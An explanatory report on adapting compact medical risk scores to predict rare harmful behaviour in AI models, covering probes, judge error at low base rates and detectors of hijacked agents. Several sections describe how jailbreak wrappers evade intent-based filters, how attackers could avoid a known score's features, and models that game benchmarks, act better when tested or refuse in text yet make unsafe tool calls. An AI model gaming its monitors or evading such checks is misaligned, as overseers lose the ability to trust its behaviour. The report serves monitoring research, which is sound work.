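# Compact risk scores for rare harmful behaviour in AI models

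## What a compact risk score is

A compact risk score is a rule for turning a few observable facts about a case into a probability. Each fact carries a small number of points, the user adds them up, and a table or formula converts the total into the chance of some bad outcome. Doctors, parole boards and lenders use such rules, and *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2019) traces them back to a parole model of 1928. This report examines whether they could also work for AI models, where the bad outcome is a rare harmful behaviour, such as a language model helping a user plan an attack or an agent deleting files it should not have touched.

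One well-known medical score, CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more add one point each, and an earlier stroke or mini-stroke adds two. A patient with no points has a risk of 1.9%, a patient with three points 5.9%, and a patient with all six 18.2%. A panel of experts chose those points by hand. Researchers can also fit the points to data, and then the usual link between the total and the probability is the logistic function:

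p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + c × s)))

Here s is the total, a sets the risk at zero points, and c sets how fast the risk rises. Each extra point multiplies the odds by the same factor, which is about one and a half for CHADS2. How many facts count as "a few" is a matter of taste. Profitlich and Sonntag (2019) built software that lets kidney specialists generate their own scores, and mostly aimed for five to seven facts (*Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models*).

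Five terms recur throughout this report. A *case* is the unit being scored, in medicine a patient. The *outcome* is the event to predict, as recorded by a stated procedure. A *candidate predictor* is any feature that researchers consider including in the score, and the *derivation set* is the set of cases they use to choose the predictors and set the weights. *External validation* is testing the finished score, unchanged, on cases from a different source, such as another hospital, decade or population. This test matters because a score tends to look better on its derivation set than on new cases, often much better, as Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*.

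### A medical score from start to finish

Endometriosis is a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. Diagnosis takes six to eight years on average, so a low-cost tool for deciding whom to refer would be useful. *Development of an early prediction model for endometriosis risk* (Mishra, Baneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SAFE (Simplified Adolescent Factors for Endometriosis), built from a long-running Australian study of women's health.

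The derivation set was 5,340 women born between 1989 and 1995, of whom 585 (11.0%) had the outcome. Most of these cases came from the woman's own report that a doctor had diagnosed her, and 176 of the 585 had no surgical confirmation yet. The candidate predictors came from a questionnaire about pelvic pain, periods, smoking in the family, premature birth and relatives with the disease. The team used only symptoms from the teenage years so that the predictors came before the diagnosis, and the answers for ages 16 to 19 predicted best.

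To choose among the candidates, Mishra and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples, each a random redraw of the derivation set in which some women appear several times and others not at all. In every sample they fitted a logistic regression with all the candidates in it. They kept a factor if it reached statistical significance (p below 0.05) in at least half of the samples. Six factors passed:

- pelvic pain often or very often
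- seeking treatment for that pain
- taking painkillers for it
- heavy menstrual flow
- painful periods by age 19
- a family history of endometriosis

A question could predict the disease well on its own and still be left out of the score. The severity of pelvic pain separated women with and without the disease better than its frequency did, but frequency was kept and severity was dropped, presumably because the other pain questions already provided most of the information that severity would have added.

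The team refitted a regression on a random 75% of the derivation set, and the six factors had quite different weights. Painful periods multiplied the odds of endometriosis by 4.16, family history by 3.29 and heavy flow by only 1.25. SAFE replaces these weights with one point per factor, for a total between 0 and 6. Among the women in that 75%, 2.6% of those with no points had endometriosis, 10.7% of those with one, 19.4% with two, 25.1% with three and 54.0% with four or more.

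Mishra and colleagues tested the score on the remaining 25% of the younger women and on an older cohort, born between 1973 and 1978. The results below use four measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Sensitivity is the share of women with the disease whom the score flags. Specificity is the share of women without the disease whom it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged women who have the disease. The last three depend on the cut-off for flagging, which here is two points or more.

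| Sample | Women | With endometriosis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (75% of younger cohort) | 4,005 | 10.6% | 0.79 | 59.6% | 83.4% | 29.9% |
| Internal test (other 25%) | 1,335 | 11.9% | 0.79 | 64.2% | 82.6% | 33.3% |
| External test (older cohort) | 4,077 | 16.1% | 0.71 | 46.7% | 85.7% | 38.7% |

Dropping the fitted weights barely lowered the AUROC. The full regression reached 0.81 in training and 0.72 in the older cohort, while the unweighted count reached 0.79 and 0.71.

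The internal result is less impressive than it looks. Mishra and colleagues picked the six factors using the whole younger cohort, including the quarter they later used as a test, so those women had already influenced the score. The older cohort is a fairer test, and there the score missed more than half of the women with the disease. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, was also worse. A woman with no points had an 8.0% chance of endometriosis in the older cohort, three times the figure in training. Mishra and colleagues attribute the missed cases to timing, since the older women were diagnosed about eight years later in life and may never have had symptoms in their teens, or may have forgotten them. Even this cohort came from the same national study, so SAFE has yet to be tested in another country. One good result abroad would not validate it permanently,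 as *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues.

The team chose a cut-off of two points to maximise sensitivity plus specificity, but by their own figures a cut-off of one point gives a slightly higher total in the training sample and in the older cohort. In the training sample, the one-point cut-off catches 87.5% of the women with the disease but correctly clears only 55.7% of those without it. The choice therefore depends on whether a clinic would rather miss more women who have the disease or flag more who don't.

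### What takes the place of the patient

AI research has produced parts of such a score for harmful behaviour (predictors, labels and tests) but has not yet combined them. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) comes closest in form. It puts three measurements of a model's internal state into a logistic formula much like the one above, but the formula predicts whether the model will fail when something disturbs its input, which is a measure of reliability rather than harm.

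Anyone building a compact risk score must first decide what counts as a case. Each of the four options has a different population, meaning the full set of cases to which the score's probabilities should apply.

A case can be a single **prompt**, the text that a user submits. The population is the stream of prompts that a service receives, which a public dataset may resemble only loosely. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) illustrates the problem. Its classifiers for harmful requests kept their ranking ability on two successors of the model they started from. But a decision threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

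A case can also be a **conversation or an agent run**, which is the whole series of steps a model takes on a task. The population is all the conversations or runs in some deployment over some period. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) works at this level and reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real datasets that differ from the synthetic conversations its classifiers were trained on. Its outcome is a situation in which an error could badly hurt the user, which is much more common than an actual harmful act and presumably easier to detect.

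*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) gives an example closer to the harmful act itself, in which each case is a single response. The experimenters inserted either a refusal or the harmful choice into the model's answer. The model then took the harmful action in 71 of 2,520 responses after an inserted refusal and in 2,483 of 2,520 after an inserted harmful choice. Knowing which text was inserted is enough to predict the outcome almost perfectly, but in ordinary use nothing is inserted, and an observer would have to find an equally predictive sign in what the model produces unaided.

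When the case is a whole **model**, the population is all the models that developers have released or might release. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) presents a commercial testing platform and reports mean safety scores from 86.2% for the best model to 52.4% for the worst. Twenty cases would be a very small derivation set in medicine, and twenty models provide less information than twenty unrelated patients because models from the same developer resemble each other.

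Finally, a case can be a **training dataset**, and the population is the datasets on which a developer might further train a model. This is useful because the developer can get a warning before spending money on the training. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses 40.75% of the time before training on one harmless-looking dataset and 44.85% afterwards. The paper's method had predicted 52.10%. For a second dataset, it predicted 47.25% and the actual rate was 41.85%. The method ranked the two datasets correctly, but it overestimated both rates by more than the 4.10 percentage points that the first dataset actually added.

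These choices change what external validation requires. A score for prompts might be tested on prompts from another service's users, and a score for models on those from a developer whose products were not used to derive the score. Passing one of these tests does not count as passing the other.

### The raw material: activations, probes, features and judges

SAFE drew on questionnaires. For an AI model, some predictors are just as visible, such as the wording of a prompt or the tools an agent can use. Others come from the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes when the model processes text.

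An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns, for instance, the probability that a request is harmful. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and only later as safety monitors. Probes are appealing because they need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. But a probe is not necessarily compact in the sense used here, because a plain linear probe has one weight for each activation, and there can be thousands.

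Those individual numbers also mean little to a human reader. One unit in the network may respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the model packs more concepts into its activations than it has units to hold them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this explanation as a hypothesis, not an established fact. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to separate the mixture. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from just a few of them. Training penalises errors in the rebuilding and the use of too many directions at once. Each entry in the dictionary is an *SAE feature*. Some features respond to something a person can name, and another language model usually writes the label after processing the texts on which the feature is most active. A dictionary can contain millions of features,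 each of which is a candidate predictor for a risk score.

The outcome also needs a source, which in the endometriosis study was a doctor's diagnosis. In AI work it is usually a *judge*, a model or classifier that labels outputs as harmful or harmless. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, a lightweight model first sorts each record into a risk category, and a second model scores it against a written rubric. Judges from other model families can then score the same records to show how much the results depend on the choice of judge.

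### The case for keeping it small, and the case against

A short score is easy to check. Ustun and Rudin explain that such scores are popular because users can see what each fact contributes and overrule the result when they know something the score leaves out. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* that a student accused of cheating should be able to learn why the software classified her text as machine-written.

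A compact risk score can also take little compute to run, which matters when a service handles enormous numbers of conversations. The evidence for this comes from the probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which performed about as well as medium-sized language models doing the same job while using a small fraction of the compute. The paper recommends using them as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations to a method that needs more compute.

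For rare harm, the most important argument for a compact score is statistical. Each weight has to be estimated, and a handful of harmful cases is too few to estimate many weights reliably. Collins and colleagues show this with data on injured patients, using a model with four real predictors and ten that were noise. The model's AUROC on the full data was 0.815. When they fitted it to small samples and tested it on those same samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1.

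*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* attributes this overfitting to having too few outcome events relative to the number of candidate predictors, and to selecting among those candidates. When a score's six SAE features are picked from a million, there are a million chances for a feature to match the outcome by coincidence, which may largely remove the benefit of having few weights to estimate.

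The first argument against a compact score is that it can lose accuracy. For SAFE the loss was trivial. The evidence for AI is mixed, and the best figures come from text detection. Dugan and colleagues compared classifiers that used all SAE features with classifiers that used only features whose labels described them well. They set the cut-off so that 5% of human texts would be wrongly flagged. On one unfamiliar test set, the restriction lowered the share of machine-written texts caught from 81.8% to 61.3%. With SAEs first tuned on the relevant kind of text, it made almost no difference (89.1% and 89.2%). A conventional neural detector, which is harder to interpret, was nearly perfect on familiar text but caught only 53.2% on the same unfamiliar set, so opaque detectors are not necessarily more reliable. The restriction selected features for readability and did not aim for a small number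 of them, so a cut to half a dozen could reduce accuracy further.

Monitors that use little compute also tend to fail on subtle cases. To address this, *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) proposes a classifier that can stop early on clear inputs and add more complicated terms for doubtful ones. This is a sensible design, but it gives up the fixed, short sum that makes a score easy to audit.

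The other worry is gaming. Medicine offers little guidance here because few patients try to game a questionnaire about period pain, whereas users of AI models do try to get around safeguards. An attacker who knows which six features a score uses can try to avoid them. Models may also game the score. Barez and colleagues describe models that reach high benchmark scores through shortcuts, and others that recognise a test and behave better during it. A developer who trains a model until its risk score falls could end up with one that no longer shows the six signs but is as dangerous as before. These arguments do not establish how much easier a short score is to game than a long one, which would have to be measured.

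## Defining the harmful outcome

SAFE, the endometriosis score, predicts a doctor's diagnosis. A score for AI models could predict any of three things that people loosely call harmful: the intent behind a request, the content of the model's output, or the damage that follows. For example, someone may ask how to make a poison, the model may or may not explain it, and the explanation may be wrong or never used. Intent is a property of the request, so a labeller can record it before the model responds. Content depends on the request, the model, its settings and chance, because models usually generate text with some randomness. Damage depends on all of these and on what people and software do with the output.

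Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the criterion researchers care about, which only an ideal expert could apply, from the judge used in its place in an experiment. They also point out that a precise criterion can be worthless, such as a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful. A risk score can therefore fail because its builders chose the wrong outcome or because they labelled the right one badly.

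### An intent score tested on outcomes

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score for harmful intent also predicts harmful output. Their main score uses a model's attention, the numbers that set how strongly one position in a text draws on another. They measured attention at a few positions they inserted before the user's message, so that these positions stayed the same whatever the user wrote. A classifier trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts turned the measurements into a score between 0 and 1. On other prompts from the same dataset, the score separated harmful from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.985.

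For the test, Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 benign goals from a public benchmark. Each goal appeared once as a plain request and once inside a *jailbreak*, extra text meant to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The jailbreaks came from five families, each applied to 20 harmful and 20 benign goals, so the presence of a jailbreak did not indicate whether the goal was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to both versions of the harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled the responses.

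Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 0.05 to 0.27. It also made these requests score as safer, and the AUROC for telling harmful from benign intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 attacks succeeded and 73 failed. Within this group, a high score was a sign that the model would refuse. The score's AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), which means that a randomly chosen failed attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time.

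Luo and colleagues also calculated how this would affect a filter. They set the cut-off to block 5% of benign prompts (it actually blocked 5.7%). The filter then stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones, letting 23 of the 27 successful attacks through. Successful attacks made up 27% of all attacks, but 35.4% of those that passed the filter. The filter still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have at the same benign block rate, but most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. A looser cut-off, meant to block 10% of benign prompts, stopped 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones.

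Part of the reversal may arise because blatant requests get high scores and are refused, while milder ones get low scores and are answered. The plain requests fit this pattern, with an AUROC of 0.128, although only five of them succeeded. This can't explain the whole reversal, because the negative relation remained after Luo and colleagues adjusted for the plain version's score, its outcome and the wrapper family. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. Some jailbreaks weaken a model's internal signal for refusal while its signal for harmfulness stays high, and others lower the harmfulness signal itself. An intent score would predict success poorly in the first case and would drop exactly when the attack works in the second. Luo and colleagues favour an account of this kind but treat it as a hypothesis.

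The problem with the intent score was largely its training label. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same internal measurements but used the recorded outcomes as labels, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful requests with goals that were not in its training data. When tested on a wrapper family left out of training, it reached 0.875. On 350 adversarial prompts from another public dataset, WildJailbreak, the approach reached 0.725, against 0.651 for the best model that used only the prompt's words. The result for left-out families is encouraging but limited, since all five families are fixed templates applied to the same pool of goals. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on successful attacks did worse than chance on unfamiliar attack methods.

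All of the main results are based on 27 successes. Two of the five wrapper families produced 21 of them, and the other three produced two each. When attacks are compared only with others from their own family, the AUROC rises from 0.220 to 0.333, and within the two larger families the interval just reaches chance. No human checked the labels. A second model, Qwen3-14B, labelled only 14 of the 27 as harmful, although the AUROC was still 0.220 under its labels. Tests with seven stronger attack methods and two other models gave several results below chance and none clearly above it. However, these tests reuse one pool of 200 goals, and Luo and colleagues estimate that 23 such results provide about as much information as two and a half independent ones. The evidence is enough to show that an intent score need not predict success, but not that the relation is usually negative.

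Even as a measure of intent, the score deteriorated on unfamiliar prompts, and its probabilities became inaccurate before its ranking did. On WildJailbreak the AUROC was still 0.850, but the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies had grown from 0.045 to 0.366. Recalibrating the score on its original data narrowed that gap to 0.146 but made the results worse on another test set. Heavier changes to the prompts destroyed the ranking too. When Luo and colleagues made both harmful and benign prompts unreadable by encoding them, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, it was 0.85 to 0.89, but a simple count of character frequencies did even better, so the score was probably detecting the encoding.

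### From harmful text to harm done

A builder who predicts outputs instead of intent must still decide how bad an output has to be to count as harmful. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) requires a harmful response to be unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to the person asking, and notes that judges easily mislabel responses that meet only some of these conditions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful attacks as successes. Under a stricter rule, some of those cases would be labelled harmless, and a score fitted to the stricter labels could have different predictors.

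Usefulness is easy to overlook because it is hard to check. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking them. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusal on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. Similarly, a model that complies with a request for bomb instructions may give ones that don't work, and a label based on compliance would then overstate the harm.

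The opposite mistake is to count every refusal as a safe outcome. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests in an ordinary chat and in a setting with tools, such as one that places a trade or changes a student's grade. Simple programs checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also reports models that refuse in text but call the tool anyway. A risk score based on chat transcripts would count these cases as harmless.

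Command R's rate was low because it seldom called a tool. It did so on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so a change that made it more likely to use tools could considerably increase the harm. The outcome is also a proxy, because the programs checked the content of the model's tool calls and did not measure any damage.

Damage further depends on how many people an output reaches. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules:

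rate = (views of violating items) / (views of all items)

The builder of a risk score has to decide whether each harmful output counts as one case, regardless of how many people see it. If one image in 1,000 breaks the rules but attracts 5,000 of the 10,000 views, the rate is 0.1% by item and 50% by view. The same choice arises for text, which one user may read in private or an agent may publish to thousands.

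### How judge errors distort a rare outcome

Suppose now that the builder has settled on the right outcome and uses a judge to label it. Let p be the true share of harmful cases. The judge correctly flags p × sensitivity of all cases. It wrongly flags a share 1 − specificity of the harmless ones, which make up 1 − p of the total. Adding the two gives the rate that the builder observes:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

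Take a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999. Among a million cases, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless cases, which is about 1,000. The observed rate is 1,090 in a million, about 11 times the true one, and roughly 92% of the positive labels are false. The same judge does much better when harm is common:

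| True rate | Observed rate | Observed ÷ true | Share of positive labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.09% | 0.91 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.999% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.190% | 1.9 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.109% | 10.9 | 92% |

At a true rate of 1 in 100, the observed rate is almost exactly right, but only because the missed cases and false alarms cancel. Below that rate, false alarms outnumber missed cases. Dobi and colleagues show that, for rare outcomes, low sensitivity can at worst cause all the harm to be missed, while the relative error from false positives grows without limit as the true rate falls. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to keep false positives down.

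False labels also distort the score's weights. Suppose a feature raises the rate of harm tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. With the judge above, the observed rates are 0.109% and 0.190%, so the feature appears to raise the risk only 1.7-fold. Worse, a feature that merely causes false labels can look like a strong predictor, since most of the cases labelled harmful in the derivation set are the judge's mistakes.

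Missed cases distort the ratio less than false alarms do. If the judge never raised a false alarm and caught 90% of harmful cases both with and without the feature, both rates would shrink by a tenth and the ratio would still be ten. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) uses this argument to defend its odds ratios, which for a rare outcome are nearly the same as ratios of rates. In the logistic formula for a risk score, missed cases of this kind mainly lower the baseline, a, and hardly change the points. The paper could ignore a false-positive rate of up to 1.5% because it recorded its outcome in about 11% of cases, but that rate would be too high to ignore for an outcome that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases.

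A specificity of 0.999 is also optimistic by current standards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a set of three automated evaluators with 600 human labels. The evaluators missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, and they wrongly flagged 7.6% of the harmless cases about chemical threats and under 3% of those in other fields. The judges chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, and the document advises against treating its unsafe-response rates as precise estimates. Even the rule-based programs that Gupta and colleagues wrote flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs. With a false-positive rate of 3%, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would be measured as about 3%, 300 times too high. Automated judges may make fewer errors on ordinary conversations, which are easier to judge than responses to jailbreaks, but their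 false-positive rates would have to fall by a very large factor to measure behaviour this rare.

The choice of judge can also determine whether the same responses show a serious problem or almost none. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several judges with human labels on 596 responses. A dedicated classifier identified 97.4% of the harmful responses, while three general-purpose language models identified between 6% and 65%. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), one judge wrongly marked about 1.4% of responses to the 20 hardest prompts as successes, and these false positives were nearly all of the successes it recorded.

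### Repairing the labels

People can check the cases that the judge flags. In the example, they would read about 1,090 cases out of a million, which is feasible, and accurate reviewers would remove the 1,000 false alarms. They would not find the 10 harmful cases that the judge missed. Only about one in 100,000 of the roughly 999,000 unflagged cases is harmful, so a random sample of any reasonable size would probably contain none.

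Reviewers also make systematic mistakes when looking for something rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority of seven opinions raised the miss rate further. If each reviewer independently catches a harmful case with probability q, a majority of three catches it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is less than q whenever q is below one half. When q is 0.4, the majority catches only 35% of harmful cases. In the worked example, about 1 flagged case in 12 is truly harmful, so harmful cases would be similarly rare for people checking a judge's output. The miss rate could be quite different for conversations than for cell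 images.

Epping and colleagues also found ways to reduce the problem. On a medical labelling platform, they kept cancerous cells at 20% of the images to be labelled and varied their share of the practice images, on which participants got feedback. When half of the practice images were cancerous, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. When 20% of the practice images were cancerous, the best results came from adjusting the probabilities against images with known answers, first for each participant and then for the group. The group's miss rate fell to around 9%, compared with 28% for yes-or-no votes, with false alarms at about 3%. An AI developer could copy this by mixing conversations with known labels into the reviewers' queue.

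Adding more automated judges may be cheaper, but how much it helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If the builder used two judges like the one above and counted only the cases that both flagged, a million cases would yield 81 true positives and one false positive, provided the judges' errors were independent. If the second judge instead repeated a tenth of the first one's false positives, 100 false positives would remain.

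Judges share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provide as much information as 3.51 independent ones, even when they are unanimous, and finds that mixing model families or prompt styles does not remove the shared errors. Neither result comes from labelling rare harm, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Panels still have some value, since at Pinterest a majority vote of three language models caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms than a typical single model.

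The third remedy leaves the labels as they are and corrects the total. Solving the earlier formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for language-model judges, along with confidence intervals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from a separate set of cases with trusted labels. With the exact values from the example, the formula returns the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

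In practice nobody knows the exact values. If the builder's estimate of the specificity is 0.9995 instead of 0.999, the corrected rate is 6.6 in 10,000. If the estimate is 0.9985, the corrected rate is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real instance from film recommendations, where the specificity rested on three labelled items and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

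Var(p) ≈ [Var(observed rate) + p² × Var(sensitivity) + (1 − p)² × Var(specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

When p is tiny, uncertainty about the sensitivity has almost no effect on this expression, but uncertainty about the specificity still has its full effect. The builder therefore needs many harmless cases with trusted labels. In the example, it takes about 400,000 to reduce the standard error of the specificity to half the true rate of harm. The denominator makes the problem worse when the judge is poor, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that corrected estimates can then degrade sharply.

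A judge that misses most cases can flag none, which leaves no positive rate to correct for the misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for agents that handle transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect and flagged nothing in one dataset. An observed rate of zero from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

The formula also assumes that the judge errs equally often on all kinds of cases. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cyber security, so a correction based on the average would understate the rate in biology and overstate it in cyber security. Dobi and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing the cases for human checking with the same sampling method as the cases being measured. Even a perfect correction gives only the overall rate. It does not identify which 90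 of the 1,090 flagged cases are real, so people still have to read the flagged cases before using them to choose predictors for the score.

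## Base rates and what a warning means

A score's precision is the chance that a case it flags is harmful. Even after a builder has dealt with the labelling errors, precision depends on how common harm is as well as on how good the score is.

Let p be the base rate. As in the formula for the observed rate, correct flags make up p × sensitivity of all cases and false alarms (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Precision is the correct flags' share of the total:

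precision = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, a score applied to a million cases would flag 80 of the 100 harmful ones. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless cases, which is 9,999. Only 80 of the 10,079 flagged cases would be harmful, so the precision is about 0.8%.

The same formula is simpler in odds, the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm:

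odds after a flag = p / (1 − p) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the score is to flag a harmful case than a harmless one. Here it is 80, so a flag raises the odds that a case is harmful from 1:9,999 to about 1:125. A precision of 50% means odds of 1:1, which would take a likelihood ratio of 9,999. Even perfect sensitivity would raise the ratio only to 100. With sensitivity unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.008%.

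Likelihood ratios also show which benchmark results carry over to other base rates. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models at spotting made-up references. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.3%, although Gemini found fewer of the fakes. Those figures imply likelihood ratios of about 2 and 5. Gemini's flags would be more precise than GPT-5.1's at any base rate, but the precision of both would change with the base rate. A detector can also catch most of the harm even though its flags provide almost no information. In *StepShield* (2026), a pattern-matching guard caught 86% of rogue agents but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 8.9%, barely above the base rate of 8.1%.

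### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so it is the same whether harmful cases make up half of the population or one in a million. It also averages over every cut-off, including ones that nobody would use for a rare outcome because they flag half the harmless cases.

Two scores can have the same AUROC but very different precision when harm is rare. In an invented example, score A ranks half of the harmful cases above every harmless one and ranks the other half no better than chance. Score B has only two values, and it gives the higher one to 75% of harmful cases and 25% of harmless cases. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the right cut-off on A flags half of the harmful cases with no false alarms, while only 0.03% of the cases B flags are harmful.

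F1, a common summary that combines precision and sensitivity, depends on the base rate, but benchmarks contain far more harm than real traffic does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore reports the sensitivity that monitors reach while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. This is a better measure, but 10% is a high limit. A monitor that flagged 10% of harmless conversations would have a likelihood ratio of at most 10, and if 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, its precision would be at most 0.1%.

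### Detectors of hijacked agents

An attacker can plant instructions in emails or web pages, and an agent that reads them may follow those instructions instead of the user's. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for such hijacks in the record of a finished session. They first audited eleven earlier evaluations of similar detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

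Abbasi and colleagues' main dataset, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in five domains, such as banking and email. The detector closest to a compact score is a logistic regression on ten behavioural features, including the number of steps, the variety of tools and the length of the text the tools returned. A combined regression adds a count for each known tool. A small neural network processes the tool calls in order along with the ten features, and a text classifier uses all the words in the record. Abbasi and colleagues set each cut-off to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and calculated the precision at lower base rates. The last column below extends their calculation to all four detectors.

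| Detector | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Combined regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Neural network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 1.5% |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 | at least 77% | at least 14% |

At a base rate of 2%, the combined regression raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% it raises about 250, even though its AUROC of 0.879 would look respectable in most papers.

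Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session. AgentDrift includes *hard negatives*, harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The combined regression flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions. At a 2% base rate, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, 3.9% when all were hard, and 7.6% with the test set's mixture, in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard. Anyone who reports a precision therefore needs to describe the harmless cases as well as the base rate.

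Deployed agents also acquire tools that the training data did not cover. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names at test time. With every name hidden, the AUROC of the combined regression fell from 0.879 to 0.787 and the neural network's from 0.936 to 0.674. The ten-feature regression uses no tool names, so it stayed at 0.830 and went from the worst of the three to the best. The order changed when about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. False alarms rose even more. With every name hidden, the combined regression flagged 65.7% of harmless sessions and the network 73.7%. At a base rate of 2%, the precision of both would be 3% or less, even if they caught every attack.

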